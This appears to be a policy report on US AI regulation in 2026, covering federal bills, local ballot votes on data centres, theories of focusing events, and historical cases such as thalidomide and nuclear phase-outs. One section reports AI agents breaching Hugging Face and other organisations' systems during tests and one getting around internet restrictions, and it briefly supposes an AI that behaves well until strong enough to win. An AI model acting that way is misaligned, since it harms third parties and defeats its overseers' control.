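| Cantwell's standards and audits | Yes, if the standards test for it | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, but only by informing the government | No |
| CLAIM Act | Indirectly, through the threat of lawsuits | No |
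| Ending a tax break for equipment, including data centres | No | Indirectly, by making them dearer to build |
| State moratoriums on data centres | Indirectly, by limiting computing power | Yes |

Democrats campaigned mostly on the problems in the last column, so they could keep their promises to voters while postponing work on model safety.

### The case for lighter rules

The administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and it has opposed stricter rules even from its own party. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.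 AI may have had little to do with his win, but opposing the White House on the issue didn't stop him from winning.

The industry also argues for uniform rules because some state laws conflict, says Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). For example, companies may have to verify users' ages while facing limits on collecting the personal information needed to do so, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

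This is a reasonable objection to fifty different laws on chatbots or hiring tools, but it is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's main duties, which apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so almost the whole estimate depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

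Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opportunity because any AI law has to survive it, which gives Congress a reason to write a light law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Democrats want safety duties and the White House wants a single national standard, so they have something to trade. The obvious concession would be the stricter state laws that Trahan's new version protects.

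Whether Democrats should make that concession depends largely on how soon they think a point of no return could come. If it is decades away, they lose little by waiting until 2029 for a president who might sign a stronger law. If it could come before 2030, audits that start in 2028 are much more valuable than better ones that start in 2030. But a deal that overrides state laws would also increase reliance on the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, and Trump chooses the Secretary until January 2029.

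## Direct votes on technology

On 3 November 2026, the same day as the US congressional elections, voters in dozens of towns decided whether to allow data centres, and nearly all of the towns chose limits. These decisions did not require a Senate supermajority or the president's signature. But a town controls only what developers build inside its borders, and nobody has yet used a direct vote to set rules for AI models.

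### From petition to law

In an *initiative*, citizens write a law and collect signatures to force a vote on it. In a *referendum*, they force a vote on something officials have already decided, such as rezoning farmland for a data centre. Councils can also put questions to voters. Some votes are only advisory, so officials can ignore the result.

A typical statewide initiative takes five steps:

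1. The sponsors write the full text and file it with a state official, who checks it and often writes the summary that voters will see.
2. They collect signatures before a deadline. The number they need is usually a percentage of the votes cast in the last election for governor.
3. Election officials check the signatures and strike out invalid ones.
4. The state holds the vote, normally at the next general election.
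5. If the measure passes, officials certify the result and the text becomes law, unless a court blocks it.

Only 26 US states allow statewide votes on citizens' petitions, according to Deseret News (2026). There is no federal equivalent, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Several other countries have held national referendums on nuclear power. In the European Union, a million signatures only oblige the Commission to reply.

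Many US cities and counties have their own procedures for direct votes, and small places can hold them quickly. The table draws on Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) and an account of the Harwood vote by the reporters Thornton and Ford.

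| Place | Valid signatures needed | Signatures collected | Time to a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood, North Dakota | 40 | 91, in three days | 14 months after the rezoning |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 1,122 | 1,529 | 9 months after the rezoning |
| Coweta County, Georgia | 10,971 | 11,065 valid | 9 months after the rezoning |
| Ohio, statewide | about 413,000, rising to about 459,000 | about 150,000 by mid-November | at least 19 months after approval to collect signatures |

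Nine months is short by political standards. In that time, the length of task AI can complete would grow 2.4-fold if it doubled every seven months and 4.8-fold if it doubled every four, the two rates used earlier. Over a two-year House term, it would grow 11-fold to 64-fold.

Statewide votes are much harder to get. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Ohio's attorney general approved its petition on 26 March 2026, which left 14 weeks to collect enough signatures for that year's ballot, and the group fell far short. It is now aiming for 2027. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast for governor, so the high turnout in November raised the target. If the deadline again falls at the start of July, the group will have to collect signatures about twice as fast as it has so far, even if every signature is valid.

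Not all signatures on a petition will be valid. In Frederick County, Maryland, officials accepted 87% of the signatures on a data centre petition, which is a good result. Ballotpedia reports that officials in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't force a vote on a data centre's tax breaks at all.

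### What voters decided

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the most widely used count. It covers 41 local measures in ten states. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, approving 27 measures and defeating 13 that would have helped data centres.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, mostly caps on power or size | 12 | Approved |
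| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Requirements for a public vote on large projects | 2 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory questions opposing data centres | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory questions supporting data centres | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezonings and other decisions favouring data centres | 6 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments (Harwood) | 1 | Defeated |

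Fewer than half of the measures were bans, and nine were advisory. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) therefore overstates the result. Some of the partial bans were strict, though. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

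The larger totals in the press mostly include votes on other dates. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives the year's total as of mid-November, including six measures decided earlier in the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives at least 50, which also includes three votes then scheduled for December. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, gives at least 45 for 3 November alone. It includes measures written to stop a data centre, and deciding which ones qualify takes judgment, which probably explains the gap. A few extra measures wouldn't change the overall result.

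As of September, 31 of the 38 measures scheduled or decided came from citizens' petitions, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). Measures therefore appeared mainly in places where residents were already angry enough to organise, so the 40 victories don't mean that 98% of American towns would vote this way.

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 11 full or partial bans in the state, which passed with between 61% and 82% of the vote. Three milder measures, which created zoning reviews or required public votes, received 53%, 54.6% and 60%, but they also applied to other large developments. Voters seem to have been more willing to ban data centres than to make all large building projects harder.

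### Harwood and the December votes

Harwood's measure was also broad. In September 2025 the town of about 800 people learned that Applied Digital planned a large data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. Michael Swartz and other residents then proposed that future large projects undergo an independent technical review and a public hearing. Voters rejected the proposal by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

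The measure couldn't have stopped the existing project. The mayor said the measure would burden a small city and affect other businesses. A councillor warned that Applied Digital might try to remove its site from the city, taking the tax revenue with it. Swartz blamed the ballot's description of the measure, telling Thornton and Ford that with such wording "even I would've voted no". The vote is weak evidence of whether people in Harwood would have wanted a data centre if they'd had a choice beforehand.

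Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, forced a referendum on the city's plan to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, most of it for equipment and improvements. On 1 December, voters approved the bonds (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*), giving the industry another win. As in Harwood, construction had already begun and voters could not reject the project outright.

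Two more votes are due in December. On the 8th, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. On the 15th, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on whether to ban data centres of 25 MW or more. The proposed ban is a response to a project that hasn't started construction, so Mandan's vote should be a better test of opinion in North Dakota than Harwood's.

### What the measures stopped

Most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will probably go ahead, according to WVXU. Developers often have *vested rights*, which let them finish a project under the rules in force when they got approval or started building. In some states, these rights begin when a developer files a complete application, while others require a permit and substantial work on the site. The National Law Review advises developers to confirm the dates of their approvals and the protection that state law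 gives them.

Winning a vote can change little at first, as it did in Sprigg Township, Ohio. Residents had tried since the start of 2026 to pause construction of an Amazon data centre. In November, 53% of voters approved new zoning powers. Residents then asked the township's trustees for a one-year moratorium, but the trustees took no action. Amazon's lawyers said the company had already invested heavily and would seek permission to continue under the new rules, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*.

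Voters have more power over projects at an earlier stage. In Wilmington they reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres linked to a proposed $6 billion data centre. Sunbury's 25 MW cap probably rules out the $2 billion project that Amazon had proposed there (Hafeez, *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*). The largest test comes on 12 January 2027, when Coweta County votes on whether to repeal the rezoning for Project Sail, a $17 billion campus, and whether to ban all other data centres (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*, 2026).

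Nationally, the effect on construction still looks small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments. These totalled 2.3 gigawatts (GW), equal to about 6% of the 38 GW that developers expected to bring online by 2027. The figures cover local bans in general, not the November votes, and the article doesn't make clear where they come from.

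McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives a larger estimate of $64 billion in projects blocked or delayed by August. A proposed 800 MW project in Janesville, Wisconsin, would have cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026). At that price, $64 billion would pay for 6.4 GW, almost three times the other estimate. Neither figure can include projects that developers never proposed because they expected to lose a vote.

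Analysts cited by The Free Press Journal expect some developers to move blocked projects to other states, which would change where AI companies get their computing power more than how much they get. The National Law Review points out that a shortage of data centres can even help companies that already have them, because their sites face less new competition and may earn higher rents.

Developers have also started making concessions. Soon after the election, an industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge", promising that its members would pay for their own power and use less water, among other things, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Neither the pledge nor any of the 41 measures would require an AI developer to test a model, report an incident or delay a release, and a company can still train a model in another state and sell it in a town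 that has banned data centres.

### California's initiatives

A statewide initiative could regulate AI models, since it can do most of what a state statute can. The best evidence of how that might work comes from California, where voters have already voted on initiatives affecting technology companies.

In California, the threat of a direct vote produced a privacy law without the vote being held. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected more than 600,000 signatures for an initiative on consumer privacy. Technology companies disliked it, partly because legislators would have found it hard to amend. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before it formally qualifies, and Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed a privacy law first, which gave legislators a deadline. They passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously, and the governor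 signed it on 28 June, the last day for withdrawal. The act took effect in January 2020.

Companies can use the same procedure. A 2019 California law required many businesses to treat gig workers, such as drivers who find work through an app, as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies wrote Proposition 22 to exempt themselves and spent about $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. About 59% of voters approved it in November 2020. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it. A judge struck it down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

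AI companies had a chance to follow either example in 2026. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed an initiative on children's use of AI, and OpenAI filed a competing one. A rival measure can be a defence because, if two conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more votes prevails. In January 2026 the two sponsors combined their proposals into one, with age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. The combined measure appears not to have reached the November ballot, and it is unclear whether it won concessions from the legislature, as Mactaggart's did.

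### Speed and its costs

Direct votes can be quick where officials refuse to act, though Caughey and Warshaw found no reliable sign that direct democracy makes states more responsive on average. They let citizens bypass the legislature, which makes them attractive but also causes most of their drawbacks. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* notes that outsiders have little opportunity to improve an initiative once it qualifies. Voters can only accept or reject the whole text, so they can't fix a badly chosen threshold the way a committee can before a bill passes.

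Critics of the 25 MW cap, for example, have questioned whether it has a clear technical basis and say it relies on outdated figures for the average size of data centres, according to The National Law Review.

A fixed threshold would become outdated faster in a law about AI models, and in California the legislature generally can't amend a voter-approved statute unless the measure allows it. Sponsors can avoid this problem by creating an agency to update the rules. Mactaggart's second privacy initiative, Proposition 24 in 2020, created such an agency to regulate privacy in the state.

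Outspending opponents does not win votes as consistently as Proposition 22 might suggest. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 in 2026, according to Mother Jones. Even if the group exaggerates, the companies lost almost everywhere. Voters would depend much more on advertising to judge a complicated measure about model testing than to judge a nearby data centre, which they can assess for themselves.

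Opponents of a measure can also sue before or after the vote. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026), business groups sued one city for putting a data centre measure on the ballot, and the judge let the vote proceed but warned that a court could invalidate the result. In Coweta County, both the county and a developer expect legal challenges.

States can also override local votes. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas in November 2014. Six months later the state passed a law that barred cities from banning it, and Denton repealed its ban. Conserve Ohio's constitutional amendment would protect a data centre ban from Ohio's legislature, but not from Congress, which can preempt a state rule whether legislators or voters wrote it.

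## Accidents and sudden openings for new rules

Elections and ballot measures follow a calendar, and in the thermostatic model, policy moves in small steps between them. But some laws stall for years and then pass within months of a disaster. Political scientists have three main theories about these jumps, and according to all three, a disaster is rarely enough unless people have prepared for it.

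### Why policy jumps

For his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams in government: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes who holds office and what politicians believe about the national mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a previously blocked law can pass. It opens when somebody joins all three streams. The people who try to do this often have a solution years before anyone else wants to solve a problem with it.

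Worsening statistics can open a window, but officials often ignore them until a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm, puts the problem on the agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, and it even covered a politician's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition, under which an event has to:

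- be sudden and relatively rare;
- do harm, or reveal that harm could follow;
- concentrate the harm on a particular place or community;
- become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that the outcome depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for safer buildings and better research. No comparable group used hurricanes this way, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a long deadlock over who should pay for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. Nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island got plenty of attention,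 but two hostile camps fought over what they meant.

A chapter in Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, sets out a theory from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few things at once, so they leave most issues to small groups of specialists, agencies and interested firms. When one interest dominates such a group, it has a *policy monopoly*, usually supported by a flattering public image. Nuclear power, for example, once stood for progress and expertise. The monopoly responds to complaints with small adjustments that keep policy stable.

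If the image changes, outsiders get involved. Other committees, courts and state governments take an interest, journalists follow them, and each new participant attracts more. In the United States in the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The specialists then took over again, with a much larger budget.

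### How openings close

Downs (1972) described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, but the agencies and programmes the government created during the alarm usually survive.

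Not every problem goes through the cycle. Downs's article, excerpted in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), lists three features of those that do. Most people don't suffer much from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that opponents of a new law can use the cycle of public attention by slowing the process until people start thinking about costs. Supporters therefore try to pass a law before then.

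Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In most policy areas, activity clearly peaked when public concern was highest or just after, then fell, but not to its earlier level. In the areas where the comparison was possible, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Part of that increase may reflect the growth of the federal government, but it suggests that brief public alarm can have lasting effects.

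### The drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. In April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it, and to license their patents to competitors after three years. The industry fought the bill, and in June 1962 other senators' staff and government officials agreed on a much weaker version without telling him.

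Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, but this made little difference in Washington for more than seven months. The drug had never gone on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. On 15 July 1962, Morton Mintz told her story on the front page of the *Washington Post*. Americans then learned that the company seeking approval had already given the drug to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients.

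The Senate passed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill on 23 August by 78 votes to none. President Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's article.

Those 87 days were enough only because much of the work was already done. Kefauver had drafted a bill and held two and a half years of hearings, and the FDA already existed to enforce the new rules. Kelsey had also shown that a regulator could prevent the harm, which made it hard to argue that regulation was futile.

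The 1962 law fitted the thalidomide disaster only loosely. It did tighten safety rules by requiring the FDA to actively approve a drug, whereas an application had previously taken effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. But the law's best-known requirement was proof that drugs work, and thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous. Congress dropped Kefauver's patent rules, which had nothing to do with birth defects, from the bill. Enforcement was also slow. The FDA didn't start reviewing whether older drugs worked until 1966, and the review lasted into the 1980s.

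### A disaster that changed little

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The massacre met all of Birkland's criteria, and supporters of gun control had a proposal ready to require background checks for more gun sales. About nine in ten Americans favoured such checks in polls, but on 17 April 2013 the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end a filibuster.

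School shootings often get attention without producing laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. After Sandy Hook, gun-rights groups talked about mental illness and armed guards. Senators also knew that many gun owners would vote on this issue alone, while few supporters of background checks would. In 1962, by contrast, drug companies had money but no bloc of voters who would punish a senator for supporting safer medicines.

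### AI agents and outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their agents had acted against other parties' real computer systems. The table draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and reports by Reuters, the Associated Press, Axios, the Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

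| Date | Incident or disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests since April | On 18 August OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
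| 26 August | METR reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack | On 31 August Anthropic announces that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| Early September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| By 25 September | OpenAI discloses that agents had probed US government sites, and that another had got around internet restrictions on 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |

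The companies acted first, but most of their measures were brief. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Officials responded mainly by asking questions. House Democrats wrote to the companies to request incident reports, and New York's city council held a hearing on 5 October. An official confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the leading laboratories on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's July disclosure. Trump's voluntary accord with six technology companies came at the end of September.

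Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms, though a few senators were still trying. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only plausible measure left before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

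After the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on federal permits that also addresses data centres' effect on electricity bills, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any law on the safety of advanced models by 1 December, when Lau and colleagues still described the main bills as work in progress. That was 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The drug law was already more than six weeks old 133 days after Mintz's article.

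The theory predicts this unevenness. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, resistance to change increases at each later stage of policymaking. A committee chair can call a hearing within days, but a law has to get past everyone who can block it.

The states had little chance to respond, because most of their legislatures had finished for the year before July. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with serious incidents, but both became law in 2025.

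It is hard to say whether the incidents changed public opinion, because the repeated questions from Fox News and Quinnipiac described earlier compare dates only up to March 2026. In October, more people rated hacking into secure systems as a high risk of AI than any other danger listed, which may reflect the news. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but gives no source or earlier figure for comparison.

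### Why no law followed

Kingdon's framework suggests that the problem was ready for action but the policy proposals and the politics were not. The leading bills were only weeks old when the incidents became public, whereas Kefauver's bill had been before the Senate for 15 months. The politics were even less ready, because Trump opposed binding rules, members were about to go home to campaign, and the parties were still arguing about whether federal law should override state law.

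The incidents were also weak focusing events. They were sudden, but the victims were mostly organisations, the disclosures described no deaths or injuries, and there were no photographs like those of the thalidomide babies. The companies largely controlled when the public found out. Anthropic's first breach dated from April, but outsiders learned of it only at the end of July.

In November, a scandal about suspected Chinese intelligence contacts at the chipmaker Nvidia began competing for attention. It led members of both parties to concentrate on chip exports, and Senate Democrats promised an investigation. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which a new issue displaces an older one from public attention, although here the new issue also concerned AI.

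It is too early to conclude that the incidents won't lead to new rules. Birkland has argued that an event's effects can appear over the following two years, which for the Hugging Face incident means until July 2028. A law that followed that incident as quickly as the Oil Pollution Act followed the Exxon Valdez spill would pass in December 2027.

### The hope for a warning shot

Some people who fear a loss of control over AI expect a *warning shot*, a limited AI disaster that frightens governments into acting while they still can. For that to happen, voters and officials would have to notice the harm and be able to attribute it to AI, preferably to something a rule could change. Society would also have to still be able to pass and enforce rules afterward.

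Even a well-documented hack can be hard to attribute. Hugging Face disclosed an attack several days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give no warning.

Gradual loss of control may fail on all three counts, because the harm doesn't occur on a particular day, no single developer is to blame, and the point of no return may have passed by the time everybody agrees that something has gone wrong. It would also have the features that Downs associated with fading attention, since most people might benefit from AI at first and a slow change in who makes decisions is dull.

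COVID-19 had killed more than two million people by early 2021, but DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't a focusing event, because it spread over months and experts had expected something like it. But they add that when bad statistics pile up quickly, as they did during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, officials may react as if to a sudden shock. A rapid rise in unemployment that people blamed on AI might have the same effect, even if a slow decline in human influence did not.

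*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic argument, in which even a clear warning leaves the race between developers unchanged. In simplified form, let leading the race be worth *a* − *D* to a developer and following be worth *b* − *D*, where *D* is the expected cost of a disaster that would hit everyone. A developer decides by comparing the two, and *D* cancels:

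(*a* − *D*) − (*b* − *D*) = *a* − *b*

A warning shot makes *D* look larger but doesn't change the advantage of being first. It could speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is more likely to turn out well than its rival's. In the model, the shock has a lasting effect only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

The pauses of 2026 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without a new liability law. But the consequences weren't shared equally, because a company whose agents break into somebody else's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers that its rivals escape. OpenAI's quick return to work fits the model better.

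Waiting for a disaster also sets a very high standard of proof. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence about AI risks. Such rules would also make warning shots more useful, because investigators could find out sooner what had happened and whose system had caused it.

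### Small incidents and hasty laws

The case for optimism is that new rules may not require a single great disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare politics to a sandpile, on which slowly dropped grains can eventually set off a landslide. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues likewise finds that one-off events seldom create openings for new rules, while accumulated experience does. For example, on 25 June 2022, more than nine years after the Sandy Hook school massacre and 32 days after another in Uvalde, Texas, President Biden signed a gun law that was modest but still the most significant at the federal level in almost three decades.

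Wiblin expects the range of AI measures that both parties can support to grow as concern rises. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may be a lasting result of the incidents. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help Congress assess the causes of future incidents and respond quickly.

If each incident had an independent 5% chance of producing a law (an invented figure), 14 incidents would make a law slightly more likely than not. Real incidents aren't independent. Each one could make the next more persuasive, but people could also get used to them, as they have to data breaches, and the news may stop covering frequent incidents that hurt nobody.

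When a crisis creates an opening for new rules, legislators tend to pass proposals that already exist. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress enacted the Patriot Act, which included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. An AI accident could similarly lead to a law that gives agencies broad powers over ordinary users and barely affects how developers train models.

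Drafting mistakes are another risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, which preceded it by less than two weeks, because the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. A committee could quickly correct the definitions, but legislators in a hurry after a worse accident might not notice the gap.

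## Technologies that public opposition stopped

Most laws that follow a disaster make a technology safer and leave it on the market. Occasionally public opposition stops a technology, at least in one place and for some years, as it did with nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe, the American supersonic airliner and police use of facial recognition. In every case something else also worked against the technology, such as high costs or an easy alternative, and opponents of AI may not get similar help.

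### Nuclear power

Construction of Austria's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, began in April 1972, after parliament backed the project unanimously. In 1976 the government launched a campaign to reassure people about nuclear power, but it set off a public argument, and large demonstrations followed in 1977. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted the plant, agreed to a referendum. By the time Austrians voted, on 5 November 1978, the plant was finished and had cost the equivalent of about 1.4 billion euros today. Voters rejected the plant by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 30,068 votes.

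Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office and won a bigger majority the next year. Parliament banned nuclear power six weeks after the referendum, and the ban still stands. Austria could do without nuclear power partly because it had plenty of hydropower. Utilities also built a coal-fired power station nearby that used Zwentendorf's existing power lines, so Austrians avoided the risk of a nuclear accident at Zwentendorf but got more air pollution.

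West Germans took much longer. In February 1975 local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest, and the utility never built it. But plants opened elsewhere, and by 1990 they supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Many opponents went into politics through the Greens, who became a national party in 1980 and entered the federal government in 1998. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the plants' operators to phase out nuclear power. The two sides signed the deal on 11 June 2001, the date Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) gives for the plan.

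The exit law came about through selection, and a later election partly undid it. Angela Merkel left the law in place while she governed with the Social Democrats from 2005. After the 2009 election she formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, and in 2010 that coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel ordered the oldest reactors offline, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close all of Germany's reactors by the end of 2022. Germany postponed the last three closures to April 2023 because of the energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

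Mondo's *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel* summarises a book by Fritz Vahrenholt and Björn Peters, who argue that Merkel acted because of a state election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March and wanted to take the issue away from the Greens. Both men campaign for nuclear power, but the timing supports their claim. If they are right, this was adaptation, and it failed to achieve its aim, because the Greens won a record share of the vote and then led a state government for the first time.

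Germany reached its first national agreement on leaving nuclear power 25 years after the occupation at Wyhl, and closed its last reactor after 48 years. The exit has held despite considerable regret. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called it a strategic mistake, but there is no political agreement on restarting any reactors, according to Newstream's opinion column *Jádro je mrtvé, ať žije jaderná fúze*. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers told the government in June 2026 that a restart was "technically feasible". Even Patrick Graichen, a senior official who had opposed keeping the plants open, now says they could have kept producing electricity at fairly low cost, according to Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026).

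In Sweden, the Centre Party turned against nuclear power in 1973, and its leader became prime minister in 1976. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Sweden held an advisory referendum in which all three options would eventually end its use of nuclear power. Parliament set a deadline of 2010. But reactors supplied close to half of Sweden's electricity, and ten of the twelve were still running in 2010, when parliament voted to allow replacements.

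Sweden's return to building reactors has also been slow. In June 2026 the state decided to take 60% of a company that plans three small reactors near an existing plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). Early estimates put the cost at about 40 billion euros, and EU approval of the state aid may not come until late 2027 (Demokraatti, *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta*, 2026). The developers of another Swedish project expect their first reactor in the mid-2030s, about 25 years after parliament lifted the ban, according to the lead company, Studsvik (2026).

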